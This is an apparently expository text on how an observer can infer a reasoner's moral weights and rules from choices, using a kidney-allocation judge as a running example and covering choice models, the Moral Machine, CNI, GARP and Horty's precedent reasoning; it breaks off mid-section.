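The kidney judge says she goes by waiting time, and the observer can test that claim. She chose the younger patient in all forty of her past decisions, but the younger patient may usually have waited longer too. The observer can write twenty new pairs in which the younger patient has waited less and the two are otherwise alike. She should choose the older patient nearly every time if she goes by waiting time, and the younger if she goes by age.

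The judge's report of her rules is useful even if it turns out to be wrong, because it tells the observer where to start. With eight features, there are 255 combinations she might be using, before he considers how much weight she gives each. She may also mention something he would never have thought to vary. Nobody could have learned from verdicts on the Julie and Mark story alone that people doubted its ending. If the judge says she distrusts the hospital's estimates of how long patients will live, he can vary how certain the estimates are and see whether her choices change.

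How an investigator asks a reasoner about her rules will affect what he learns. He should let her explain herself before anyone argues with her, and avoid asking about principles right after a striking series of cases, since the order of cases may influence which principles people endorse. He could also ask her to predict her verdicts on new pairs of cases, and ask a stranger who has seen her past decisions to predict them too. If the stranger does just as well, her explanation may be only what any onlooker would infer.

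When a judge's stated principle doesn't match her verdicts, the investigator still has to decide what to do with it. The people who disowned the contact principle disliked what they had learned about their verdicts, and some might have changed them if asked. A hospital that wants to predict the judge should use the rule her choices follow. If it wants her advice on a policy, it should show her the conflict and ask whether she would give up the principle or the verdicts.

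## How can an observer estimate the weight a reasoner gives to each consideration?

Suppose the kidney judge says she weighs the years of life a patient would gain against the number of people who depend on him. She may not know how many extra years it takes to outweigh one dependent. An observer can estimate this from her choices by fitting a choice model, a statistical model that uses the features of the options to predict how likely each answer is.

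### From choices to weights

The observer first lists the features that might matter to the reasoner, such as life-years gained, dependents and waiting time. He then writes pairs of patients in which these features vary independently. If the patient who would gain ten more years always had two more dependents, the observer could estimate only the combined effect of these differences from the reasoner's choices. In both kidney experiments, the researchers drew the features of most patients at random, which kept the features from consistently varying together.

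Next he collects her choices and looks for the weights that best fit this equation:

ln [ P(A) / P(B) ] = sum over all features of weight × (A's feature − B's feature)

P(A) and P(B) are the chances that she chooses A and B respectively. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 when the odds are even and about 1.1 when they are 3 to 1 in favour of A. If *s* is the sum on the right, then P(A) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

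Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published their method for paired comparisons in 1952. Boerstler et al. and Keswani et al. both used it to model people's choices about which patient should receive a kidney.

The equation contains several assumptions. A feature has the same weight whichever patient has it, so anything the two patients share cancels out. The twentieth extra year of life counts for as much as the first. Each feature also adds to the total without affecting how much the others count, which is not true of every moral rule. The observer can relax some of these assumptions, for example by adding a constant to the equation to check whether the reasoner favours the patient on the left of the screen.

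A computer usually fits the weights. It calculates how probable the judge's actual answers would be under different sets of weights, and looks for the set that makes those answers most probable.

### A worked example

Suppose the judge gives a weight of 0.10 to each life-year gained and 0.50 to each dependent. Patient B has two more dependents than patient A, but A would gain more years.

| Extra life-years for A | Sum of weighted differences | Chance that she chooses A | Chance that two independent answers conflict |
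|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 | 62% | 47% |
| 25 | 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 | 82% | 30% |

The conflict rate is again 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now her chance of choosing A. Her weights are the same in every row and on every day, yet she often contradicts herself. So the kidney judge who chose A on Monday and B on Thursday may have had the same priorities on both days.

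The observer has to infer the weights from her answers. Suppose he gives her the first and third pairs 100 times each, in disguised form, and she chooses A 50 times in the first pair and 82 times in the third. The log-odds are 0 for the first pair and about 1.5 for the third. The 15 additional years raised the log-odds by 1.5, so each year is worth about 0.10. In the first pair, ten years balanced two dependents, so each dependent is worth about 0.50.

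Even with 200 answers, these estimates are rough. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for the weight of a life-year runs from about 0.06 to 0.14. In practice the observer would ask about many pairs once each, because a single choice can provide information about every feature on which the patients differ.

### Weights and noise

An observer can infer the ratios between a judge's weights from her choices, but can infer the size of the weights only relative to the noise in her answers. In a model described by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, the judge scores two patients, a random disturbance shifts the gap between the scores, and she picks whoever is then ahead. If all her weights and the typical disturbance doubled, she would make every choice exactly as often as before, so an observer could not distinguish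 the two cases from any number of choices.

The ratio between two weights doesn't have this problem. Dividing 0.50 by 0.10 gives 5, so one dependent is worth five life-years to her, however noisy her judgements are.

Suppose a second judge has fitted weights of 0.20 per life-year and 1.00 per dependent. She trades the two off at the same rate as the first judge but chooses more consistently, so her doubled weights don't show that she cares twice as much about both. Given the pair in the middle row, she chooses A 73 per cent of the time and contradicts herself 39 per cent of the time. Similarly, if the first judge is tired one afternoon, all her fitted weights may fall by half even though her priorities are unchanged. A change in the ratios between weights would be better evidence of new priorities.

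If a weighted sum fits a judge's answers perfectly, the observer can't find a best estimate of the overall size of her weights, because scaling them all up always makes her answers more probable. He can estimate only the ratios between the weights, and only within limits set by the pairs he has asked about.

The weights also depend on the units. A weight of 0.10 per life-year is the same as 1.0 per decade, so we can't conclude from weights of 0.50 per dependent and 0.10 per life-year that dependents matter more to the judge. In the larger experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, patients could gain from 0 to 25 years and have from 0 to 3 dependents. With our judge's weights, the full range of years is worth 2.5 and the full range of dependents only 1.5, so life-years would probably decide more of her choices.

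### Changed answers and changed weights

A person whose weights stay fixed can still give different answers to the same question, so counting reversals does not show whether the weights have changed. Keswani and colleagues therefore repeated six pairs to count reversals, and separately fitted a model to the 60 answers that each person gave in each session. They used the models from two sessions to predict the same 10,000 randomly generated choices, then measured how often the predictions agreed, correcting for chance. If two models agree on 85 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, their score is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.70.

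They split the 404 participants at the median on each measure, so "steady" here means steadier than the typical participant.

| | Steadier models | Less steady models |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people whose answers were less steady but whose fitted models were steadier resemble the judge in the worked example. They took many features into account and often reversed themselves, but their fitted weights stayed much the same. Both groups with steadier answers came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have settled on a view, or they may have been tired and wanted an easier method. Keswani and colleagues accept that they cannot tell which from the choices alone.

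The largest group, with 153 people, was less steady on both measures. Sixty noisy answers are too few to estimate eight weights precisely, so a person with fixed weights and a lot of noise would get a noticeably different model each session. The results therefore don't show that these people kept changing their priorities.

Boerstler and colleagues tested part of this problem with an imaginary judge who always followed the same list of priorities. In their larger experiment, this judge gave the kidney to whoever had waited longest, used the number of dependents to break ties, and so on down the list. Models fitted to her separate sessions agreed on only about 89 per cent of all possible pairs. For real participants, models from different sessions agreed on 80 to 83 per cent, depending on the type of model. (Models of two different people agreed on 73 to 78 per cent.) So more than half of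 the disagreement between models of the same person could arise even if she followed one rule perfectly.

Boerstler and colleagues took the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide. But their imaginary judge had no noise, and a person with fixed weights but noisy answers would also fall short of 89 per cent. A better control would be a simulated judge with each participant's own weights and noise. Keswani and colleagues reported neither kind of control. They reported a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the total shift in feature importance among the 153 people, but this is weak evidence because their measure adds up squared changes and so cannot fall.

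Comparisons over time are more informative, since steady noise should affect the results as much after two days as after eight. Agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Among the 153 people, models trained on one session also made more mistakes as more time passed since that session, although this trend was not clear for models trained on the second session. Some people's weights probably drifted a little, but growing tiredness could also explain the extra mistakes, because it would make later answers noisier.

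Both kinds of instability are associated with worse predictions. Keswani and colleagues trained a more flexible version of the choice model on 80 per cent of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate for people who were less steady on both measures was 16 percentage points higher than for people who were steadier on both, and 11 points higher than for people who were less steady on only one. Either kind of instability alone therefore seems to be associated with an increase of about 5 points.

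Some of these mistakes are unavoidable. Even an observer who knew our judge's exact weights would wrongly predict 38 per cent of her answers to the pair in the middle row.

### A whole population as one judge

The best-known use of this approach is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people. In each dilemma, the visitor chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve, which determined who died. The website varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex and social status, whether they were humans or pets, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

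The average visitor made only about 17 decisions, too few to estimate one person's weights for nine factors precisely. Awad and colleagues instead estimated the average effect of each factor across all participants. They calculated how much more likely people were to spare characters with one attribute than characters with the opposite one, averaged over all the other attributes. For example, the chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones. This was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

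An average effect of this kind can change even when the weight stays the same, because it also depends on how many close calls the experimenter includes. In the kidney example, one more dependent raises a patient's chance of being chosen from 50 to 62 per cent if the choice is evenly balanced, but only from 95 to 97 per cent if the patient was already strongly favoured.

Averaging over people also hides whether individuals waver or disagree with one another. Suppose 62 per cent of a population's answers to one kidney question favour A. Everyone might, like our judge, have a 62 per cent chance of choosing A each time, or 62 per cent of people might always choose A and the rest always choose B. A single round of answers would look the same in both cases, but if we asked everyone twice, about 47 per cent would contradict themselves in the first case and nobody would in the second.

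Some researchers treat a whole country as one judge. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a separate set of 24 weights to the Moral Machine answers from each of 137 countries. It then assigns each country a definite choice in every simulated dilemma, so a country that leans very slightly towards one option counts the same as one that is nearly unanimous.

Others have estimated weights for individuals and then combined them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) did this with about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors. According to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), the system averages people's weights, which gives minorities less than their proportional share of decisions.

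Suppose 70 per cent of people care only about life-years and 30 per cent care only about dependents, with both features measured on comparable scales. The average weights are then 0.7 and 0.3. When the two groups prefer different patients, these weights produce the minority's choice only if the difference in dependents is more than 7/3 times the difference in life-years. If the differences follow the same bell-shaped distribution, this happens in about 26 per cent of such cases, which is less than the minority's 30 per cent share of people. If the minority's weights were the exact opposite of the majority's, the average weights would never produce the minority's choice.

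Averaging raw fitted weights would also give steadier people more influence on the average than people who share their priorities but waver more, because steadier people have larger fitted weights. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size first would avoid this.

A further objection is that the estimate can depend on which answers the question allows. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in Britain and the United States whether self-driving cars should save men or women. When people had to choose one, 87.7 per cent chose women. When other participants could also choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent did. A later experiment tested whether people liked this third option only because it did not mention killing. It stated that the car would decide whom to kill, and 92.6 per cent still wanted cars to ignore gender.

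A choice model fitted to the forced answers would therefore give gender a large weight, even though almost everyone thinks it should have none. The weight would correctly predict what people choose when they have to pick, but would be a poor guide to what they think should matter. This is another reason to let the person judging the kidney case answer that either patient may have the kidney.

### A model that beats its own judge

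In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed that a model of a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person. He used the judgements of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell from personality-test scores alone whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to the clinician's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. When he compared the models and the clinicians with the diagnoses, the model was usually more accurate than the clinician it was based on. The improvement was small: the average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for the models.

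Another American psychologist, Robyn Dawes, found larger improvements in some other tasks, such as predicting students' grades. He called the method bootstrapping, because the judge seems to pull herself up by her own bootstraps. (Statisticians now use the word for something else.)

The method works by removing noise. Suppose our kidney judge's weights are correct, so that A should get the kidney in the second and third rows of the first table. She gets these pairs right 62 and 82 per cent of the time. A model that always picks the patient her weights favour gets both right every time. Asking her each question repeatedly and taking her majority answer would do much the same, but the model doesn't need repeated questions because it draws on what her answers to different questions have in common.

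Like a majority vote, the model does worse than the judge in cases where she is more likely to choose wrongly than rightly. If B ought to have the kidney in both pairs, the model is always wrong. The judge can also take into account facts that the model has no feature for, such as a patient having faked his test results to join the waiting list early.

Dawes also found that the judge's weights may contribute little. He tried models whose weights were random except that each feature counted in the right direction. In Goldberg's data, these models had an average correlation of 0.30, almost as high as the models of the clinicians. Most of the benefit seems to have come from adding up sensible features in the same way each time.

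Goldberg could show that his models were better because he had diagnoses to check them against. Ethics has no agreed set of correct answers, so nobody can run the same test on the kidney judge.

Even if we don't know the right answers, we can expect a model to be more accurate than the judge in one case, when she scores each patient's claim from 0 to 100. Her bias and noise each add to her average squared error. A model that reproduces her average score for each patient keeps the bias but removes the noise, so its average squared error is lower whatever the correct scores are. A real model will match her averages only roughly, which could cancel the gain. The guarantee also does not cover choices between two patients.

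The observer can also collect the pairs on which the judge and the model disagreed, show her both answers, and ask which she now prefers. He shouldn't tell her which answer was hers, because people readily defend an answer they believe they gave. If she usually sides with the model, its answers are better than her original ones by her own standards, although those standards may be mistaken.

A model of the judge's decisions applies her prejudices to every patient it covers, as a written rule would. But if she wrongly penalises patients with criminal records, the model lists the penalty as a number, so a critic can find it and argue that it should be zero.

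### Choosing the next question

Answering hundreds of random questions is tedious, so an observer may want to choose each question based on the answers so far, which computer scientists call active learning. To find how many life-years outweigh two dependents, he could start in the middle of the range from 0 to 25 and give A 12.5 extra years. He then tries a smaller number if the judge picks A, or a larger one if she picks B. If she always answered consistently, five questions would narrow the range to less than a year.

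This method fails badly with a noisy judge. Our judge's true balance point is ten years, but when A would gain 12.5 extra years she still picks B 44 per cent of the time. If she does, the observer will search only above 12.5 and never find the right figure. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the problem is general, because an observer learns most about a person's balance point from close calls, where people waver most.

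In a Bayesian method, the observer gives every candidate set of weights a probability, adjusts the probabilities after each answer, and next asks about a pair of options for which the likely candidates predict different choices. This method handles surprising answers better, because one such answer makes some candidates less likely without ruling them out.

Keswani and colleagues tested this method on simulated judges who weighed 3 to 15 features, and compared it with asking about random pairs. They also tested a simpler method, which is to ask about the pair closest to the current estimate of the dividing line. They argue that adaptive questioning usually relies on three assumptions: the judge's preferences stay the same, the observer has chosen the right kind of model, and the judge's answers are not too noisy.

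Both adaptive methods learned a simulated judge's preferences faster than random questioning did, as long as those preferences stayed the same. When a judge who weighed five features changed her weights early on, the Bayesian method often recovered within 10 to 20 questions. When a judge who weighed ten features changed hers after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods were often no better than random questioning for the rest of the 50-question session, and sometimes worse. They had chosen their questions using answers that no longer reflected her views.

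Adaptive questions also had less of an advantage over random ones when the observer used the wrong kind of model. In some simulations, the judge followed a short series of if-then rules while the observer fitted a weighted sum. With few features, adaptive questions then did no better than random ones, and sometimes did worse. When a judge relied on features the observer had left out, both accuracy and the benefit of adaptive questions fell.

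Even with a lot of noise, the Bayesian method beat random questions if the judge's weights were fixed and the noise affected only the final comparison. If the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, neither adaptive method had much advantage.

An observer can test which kind of noise a judge has. Suppose A would gain five more years than B and they are otherwise identical. The weighted difference is 0.5, as in the middle row of the first table, so the fixed-weight model predicts that she will pick B 38 per cent of the time. That is hard to believe if she is paying attention. If her weights vary but she nearly always counts a life-year in a patient's favour, she will almost never pick B here, though she may waver a great deal when A's extra years compete with B's dependents.

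These results come from simulations, so they show how adaptive questioning can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. As a precaution, the observer can include some random pairs and leave them out when fitting the weights. If the fitted weights predict the judge's choices well on early random pairs but badly on late ones, her priorities may have changed, and the observer could give her older answers less influence. If she answers repeated questions consistently but the weights still predict her choices badly, he has probably left out a feature or wrongly assumed that her reasons combine by simple addition.

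## How can an observer find the rules behind a set of verdicts?

A choice model adds up weighted considerations, but the kidney judge may follow a rule that a simple sum cannot represent. She might count a long wait in a patient's favour, but against him if he cheated to join the list. An observer who suspects a rule like this can look for it by comparing carefully matched cases, testing her answers for particular patterns, or working out which rules would make her past verdicts likely.

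### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose the judge gives low priority to a man who ruined his kidneys with muscle-building drugs. She may expect him to ruin the new kidney too. Or she may hold it against him that he caused his own illness, or that he was to blame for causing it.

The observer describes a second man identical to the first, except that an allergy now prevents him from taking the drugs. The reasoner gives him low priority too, so the risk to the new kidney can't be the whole explanation. The observer then describes a firefighter who ruined his kidneys by going back into a burning chemical plant for a colleague. He also caused his own illness, but she gives him normal priority. Of the three explanations, only fault fits all three verdicts. She might instead be making an exception for heroes, so the next case should be someone who was neither heroic nor at fault, such as a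 woman who took a herbal remedy that everyone believed was safe.

Frances Kamm uses this method to look for moral principles. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), she advises readers to consider as many cases as they need, and not to dismiss a verdict as an error just because it conflicts with a simple and plausible principle. She tells them to assume that some other principle accounts for all their verdicts, and to be prepared for it to surprise them.

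This advice works badly with noisy answers. If each of 20 verdicts has an independent 10 per cent chance of being a slip, the chance of no slips is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. A principle that fits all 20 verdicts will therefore usually fit at least one slip. The observer can reduce this risk by asking again about the cases on which the principle depends most.

### Rawls and the comparison with grammar

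In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls compared describing a person's sense of justice with describing a native speaker's sense of grammar. English speakers can tell at once that "the cat sat on the mat" is a proper sentence and "cat the mat on sat the" is not, but few can state the rules that separate them. A linguist looks for principles that draw the same distinctions as the speaker, and those principles may be far more complicated than anything she learned at school. Rawls thought the principles behind our sense of justice might be equally unfamiliar. (The experiments in which people could not explain their own verdicts fit this suggestion.)

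In Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts general principles and verdicts on cases until they agree. Eggleston (2010), in *Practical Equilibrium*, reports that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes two readings of this method. On the descriptive reading, the aim is to describe accurately the moral view that a person or group already holds. On the deliberative reading, which Scanlon considers primary, the aim is to work out what to believe.

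An observer needs the descriptive reading, and he has to watch for changes in the judge's verdicts while he studies them. Rawls noted that someone who learns the principles behind her judgements may want to revise those judgements, even if the principles fit them perfectly. If the kidney judge is shocked to learn that she penalises fault and stops doing so, the observer's principle still describes how she judged before. He should therefore collect her verdicts before telling her what he has found.

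Reflective equilibrium deals with noise by discarding judgements that may be unreliable, such as those people make when they are frightened or stand to gain. It also allows people to revise some of the remaining judgements, partly because even considered judgements are subject to what William Shaw, quoted by Eggleston, calls "occasional irregularities". Such revision is reasonable for someone deciding what to believe. An observer can leave out verdicts that the judge gave while exhausted, if he does so before comparing them with any principle. But if he discards verdicts because they conflict with the principle he is testing, that principle will fit whatever she thinks.

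### Mikhail's moral grammar

Some psychologists and philosophers have taken the comparison with grammar much further. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* calls their programme perhaps the most influential account of moral judgement that combines innate and cultural factors. John Mikhail, an American legal scholar, gives the most detailed version in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011).

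Mikhail proposes that when people hear about an act, they unconsciously represent it as a kind of tree diagram. The trunk runs from the agent's bodily movement through each means to the final goal, and side effects branch off. People then apply rules to the diagram, including prohibitions on killing and on harmful contact without consent, and a version of the doctrine of double effect. If someone pushes a man in front of a trolley, the harmful contact is on the trunk because it is how she stops the trolley. If she instead diverts the trolley onto a side track where a man is standing, the contact is a side effect, so it is on a branch. The rules forbid the first act and permit the second, which matches most people's judgements.

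The main criticism is that this success does not show that people have a moral *grammar*. We need to distinguish means from side effects to understand any action, including moves in chess, so the diagrams need not belong to a special moral faculty. In 2007, Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob reviewed the evidence and concluded that formal grammatical concepts were of limited value for studying moral judgement. A short list of rules, applied to people's ordinary understanding of actions, might explain the same verdicts. Children may also be able to learn moral distinctions from few examples, which would weaken the programme's argument that some rules must be innate because children draw distinctions nobody taught them.

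Linguists distinguish a speaker's knowledge of her language from her performance, which suffers when she is tired or distracted. Mikhail applies this distinction to moral judgement, so a verdict that changes with the order of the cases can count as a performance error instead of evidence against the proposed rules. This is fair if independent evidence, such as fatigue or a distracting task, shows that an error was likely. Otherwise, any verdict that conflicts with the rules could be dismissed as an error.

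### Norms, consequences and inaction

Someone who refuses to push a man in front of a trolley may be following a norm against killing, may care little about how many people die, or may simply prefer to do nothing. A single dilemma can't separate these explanations. Bertram Gawronski and four colleagues introduced the CNI model to do so in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017). The model uses four versions of each dilemma to estimate a person's or group's sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I).

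One dilemma involves a police officer and the torture of a suspect. In two versions, the officer must decide whether to torture the suspect himself, which a norm forbids. In the other two, his partner is about to do it and the officer must decide whether to intervene, which a norm requires. The suspect has either kidnapped children or stolen paintings, which determines whether acting would do more good than harm.

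The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the person picks whichever option has better consequences. If not, then with probability N she obeys the norm. If neither decides the matter, she does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. Where a norm forbids a beneficial act, she can refrain only at the second or third step, so

P(inaction) = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I.

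In the first of the 2017 studies, 201 people judged six dilemmas in all four versions. Averaging the published results over the six gives these rates of inaction:

| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting | 49% | 71% |
| Norm requires acting | 32% | 51% |

In the model, C is the difference between the two columns. This is 22 points in the first row and 19 in the second, so C is about 0.20. The difference between the rows is 17 points in one column and 20 in the other, and averages about 18.5. Norms can determine an answer only in the 80 per cent of cases where consequences have not, so N is about 18.5/80, or 0.23. I is then about 0.52, a very slight preference for inaction. Putting these values into the equation gives 50 per cent, close to the 49 per cent observed.

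In traditional dilemmas, people with more psychopathic traits are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, which makes them look concerned for the greater good. In one of the 2017 studies, people with high psychopathy scores had a C of 0.13 and an N of zero, compared with 0.27 and 0.36 for people with low scores. The high scorers cared less about consequences, and they seemed more willing to sacrifice someone because they gave little weight to the norm against it.

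### Did people see the dilemmas as the researchers did?

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, argued that the model should not separate norms from inaction, because following a norm such as "First, do no harm" often means doing nothing. They also doubted that the researchers could turn a forbidden act into a required one while keeping everything else equal. The norm against killing a patient for his organs is much stronger than the norm requiring a surgeon to stop a colleague from doing it. Interfering with a colleague also has its own consequences, such as a damaged working relationship.

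Baron and Goodwin's best evidence concerned answers that went against both the norm and the consequences. When both opposed acting, 29 per cent of answers in the first 2017 study still favoured it, and when both supported acting, 32 per cent opposed it. Baron and Goodwin suspected that many of these people did not accept the researchers' view of the norm or the consequences. They gave 100 people two of the original dilemmas and asked which option had the better outcome and which option, if any, a moral rule favoured. Between 26 and 40 per cent of answers in these versions went against both by the researchers' classification, but only 4 to 9 per cent did by people's own. Baron and Goodwin acknowledged that some people may have adjusted their classification to fit their choice, but comments such as "Quaranteen student" show that others had thought of options the researchers had not.

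Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) replied in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* that the model describes patterns in people's answers, not the thoughts behind them. They claimed only that people answer *as if* they accept the researchers' norms. In Quine's terms, the norms fit the answers but need not guide them. The researchers agreed that a preference for inaction can count as following a norm. They also accepted that there was a fault in the dilemma about paying a ransom to save a journalist when guerrillas would spend the money on weapons. Reversing the norm in it either made no clear difference to people's answers or had the opposite of the intended effect. Leaving out this dilemma changed the statistical significance of only one of 24 comparisons.

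Their other defence was that the model had fitted the data in 21 of their 23 published studies. This is weaker than it sounds, because the model uses three numbers to describe four percentages for a single group of people. The data can therefore contradict it only if consequences matter more when a norm forbids acting than when it requires acting, or the reverse. In the torture dilemma, consequences made a difference of 49 points when the norm forbade acting and 24 when it required acting. In the ransom dilemma, the differences were 23 and 32 points. Each dilemma's gap went in the same direction in all eight of the 2017 studies, but the two gaps were opposite, so they partly cancelled out when the researchers averaged the dilemmas.

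A later extension of the model lets people skip a dilemma, which provides enough extra data to estimate C and N separately for different versions. *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments* (2023) reports that C and N differ between versions. *Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) reports that the best model needed eight numbers instead of four. This is unsurprising, since some versions set one life against several and others set it against mild discomfort.

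The CNI model treats noise as part of the last step, where the person in effect tosses a weighted coin. Someone who answers entirely at random gets a C and N of zero and an I of 0.5. If a person with a C of 0.20 and an N of 0.30 answers half the questions at random, her C falls to 0.10 and her N to about 0.13, even though her moral outlook hasn't changed. A low C or N may therefore result from carelessness. Baron and Goodwin raised carelessness as a possible explanation for the finding that men are less sensitive to norms than women.

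The model is also better at describing groups than individuals. Even with 48 dilemmas per person, Gawronski and colleagues estimated the repeatability of individual scores at 0.65 for C, 0.67 for N and only 0.35 for I, where 1 is perfect. Group differences can be informative, but they don't necessarily reflect differences in what people value. Baron and Goodwin (2021), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, suggest that psychopathy may affect how people interpret ambiguous dilemmas rather than what they value.

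### Could any ranking produce these choices?

Economists can test whether a person's choices could all come from one ranking of the possible outcomes, without having to guess what she cares about.

Suppose the judge has 40 tokens to divide between herself and a stranger. In the first round, each token she keeps earns her one point and each token she gives away earns the stranger three. She keeps 36, so she gets 36 points and the stranger gets 12. In the second round, a token is worth three points to her and one to the stranger. She keeps 4, so she gets 12 points and the stranger gets 36.

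In the first round she could have had the second outcome, 12 points for herself and 36 for the stranger, by keeping 12 tokens and giving away 12. The remaining 16 tokens could have made both of them better off. In the second round she could have had the first outcome, again with 16 tokens left. So in each round she rejected the outcome she chose in the other, even though she would have had tokens left to improve on it. No ranking that treats more points as better can produce both choices.

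The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such patterns. A choice reveals that she likes an outcome at least as much as anything else she could have afforded. If a chain of these comparisons shows that she likes outcome X at least as much as outcome Y, she must not choose Y when X would have cost less than her budget.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function could have produced it. A utility function gives every outcome a score, and the person picks the affordable outcome with the highest score. The function must give higher scores to larger amounts, because a function that scored every outcome the same would fit any choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the function can be concave, which roughly means that an extra point never becomes more valuable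 as people get more points.

To find such a function, a computer looks for a score *u* and a positive number *λ* for each choice, so that for every two choices *i* and *j*

*uⱼ* ≤ *uᵢ* + *λᵢ* × (cost of outcome *j* in round *i* − amount spent in round *i*).

For the judge's two rounds, each bracket is 24 − 40, or −16. Each of her two outcomes would therefore have to score lower than the other.

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, used this test to find out whether generosity follows a consistent ranking. Volunteers divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner several times, and the number of tokens and the values of keeping and giving them varied. Over 98 per cent of the volunteers made consistent choices, not counting very small violations. This is evidence against the idea that people give money away in such games only because they misunderstand them.

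Passing GARP shows that some rule fits a person's choices, but not which rule, since a completely selfish person passes as easily as a generous one. Andreoni and Miller therefore also compared the choices with three simple rules. About 23 per cent of people kept everything, 14 per cent always made the two payoffs equal, and 6 per cent gave each token to whoever would gain more from it. The rest only came close to one of these rules.

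A single slip can violate GARP in its strict form, so economists measure how serious a violation is by how far they would have to shrink the person's budgets to remove the contradiction. The judge could have bought each rejected outcome for 24 of her 40 tokens, so her score is 24/40, or 0.60. Many researchers accept scores above 0.95 as close enough to consistent. They still have to compare a score with what random choices would get, because a test is easy to pass by luck if it has few rounds or its budgets offer nearly the same outcomes.

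In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) adapted the test to moral questions. He put the same questions to about 40 models several times, each time with different limits on the combinations of answers they could give, much as prices limit what a shopper can buy. At least one model from each major developer answered almost as if it were maximising a utility function. These models are now old, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the questions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) allows for noise by measuring how closely a model's choices satisfy each axiom. One of its measures tests a form of framing invariance, namely whether a model gives an option the same value whatever its label.

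### Ranking reasons by precedent

Judges usually give reasons for their verdicts, and an observer can use both. In 2011, the American philosopher John Horty set out a formal way to do this. In his model, a court that decides a case ranks the reason it relied on above all the opposing reasons in that case. A record of decisions is inconsistent if it ranks each of two reasons above the other, and a later court must not make a consistent record inconsistent.

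Suppose the judge decides who may join the transplant list. Young children and a long illness are reasons to admit a patient, while missed appointments and heavy drinking are reasons to refuse. She admits the first patient below because the patient has young children.

| Patient | Reasons to admit | Reasons to refuse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Young children | Missed appointments | Admitted because of the children |
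| Second | Young children, long illness | Missed appointments | Must be admitted |
| Third | Young children | Missed appointments, heavy drinking | Open |

In the first decision, the judge ranks having young children above having missed appointments. The second patient also has young children, plus another reason in her favour, so the judge could refuse her only by reversing that ranking.

The third patient's heavy drinking is a new reason to consider. The judge can refuse him because of it without contradicting her first ranking, and this would rank heavy drinking above young children. She can also admit him, which would rank young children above missed appointments and heavy drinking combined. But she can't refuse him *because* he missed appointments, since that would reverse her first ranking. The same verdict can therefore be consistent or inconsistent depending on the reason she gives.

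Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent. Horty showed that his ranking of reasons permits the same decisions as a more familiar account, in which later courts keep an earlier rule but may add exceptions to it. Here the rule "admit patients with young children" becomes "admit patients with young children unless they drink heavily".

If the judge gives no reasons, an observer learns less. If she had admitted the second patient without explanation, the observer could conclude only that young children and long illness *together* outrank missed appointments. Even a stated reason may not be why she decided as she did. This may not matter in a courtroom, because later courts have to follow the reasons on record, but it matters if the observer wants to know what produced her verdicts.

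Horty's basic model does not allow for noise. If the judge ranks young children above missed appointments in nine decisions and below them in one, the record is inconsistent. The observer can look for the fewest decisions he could set aside to make it consistent, which here is one. Setting that decision aside makes sense if it was a lapse. But if it was her latest, she may have changed her mind, and he would be discarding the best evidence of what she now thinks.

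Adding new reasons can also hide a judge's inconsistency, much as a careless judge can use particularism as an excuse. The observer should ask the judge which reasons matter before showing her the cases, and be suspicious of any she adds later.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

Shaun Nichols and colleagues have studied how people infer the scope of a rule from examples. Suppose a nurse can harm a patient in eight ways. In four she causes the harm, for example by giving him the wrong drug, and in four she allows it, for example by ignoring an alarm. A new nurse knows that the hospital has a rule, but not whether it forbids only causing harm or also allowing it. She hears about three violations, and in all three a nurse caused the harm.

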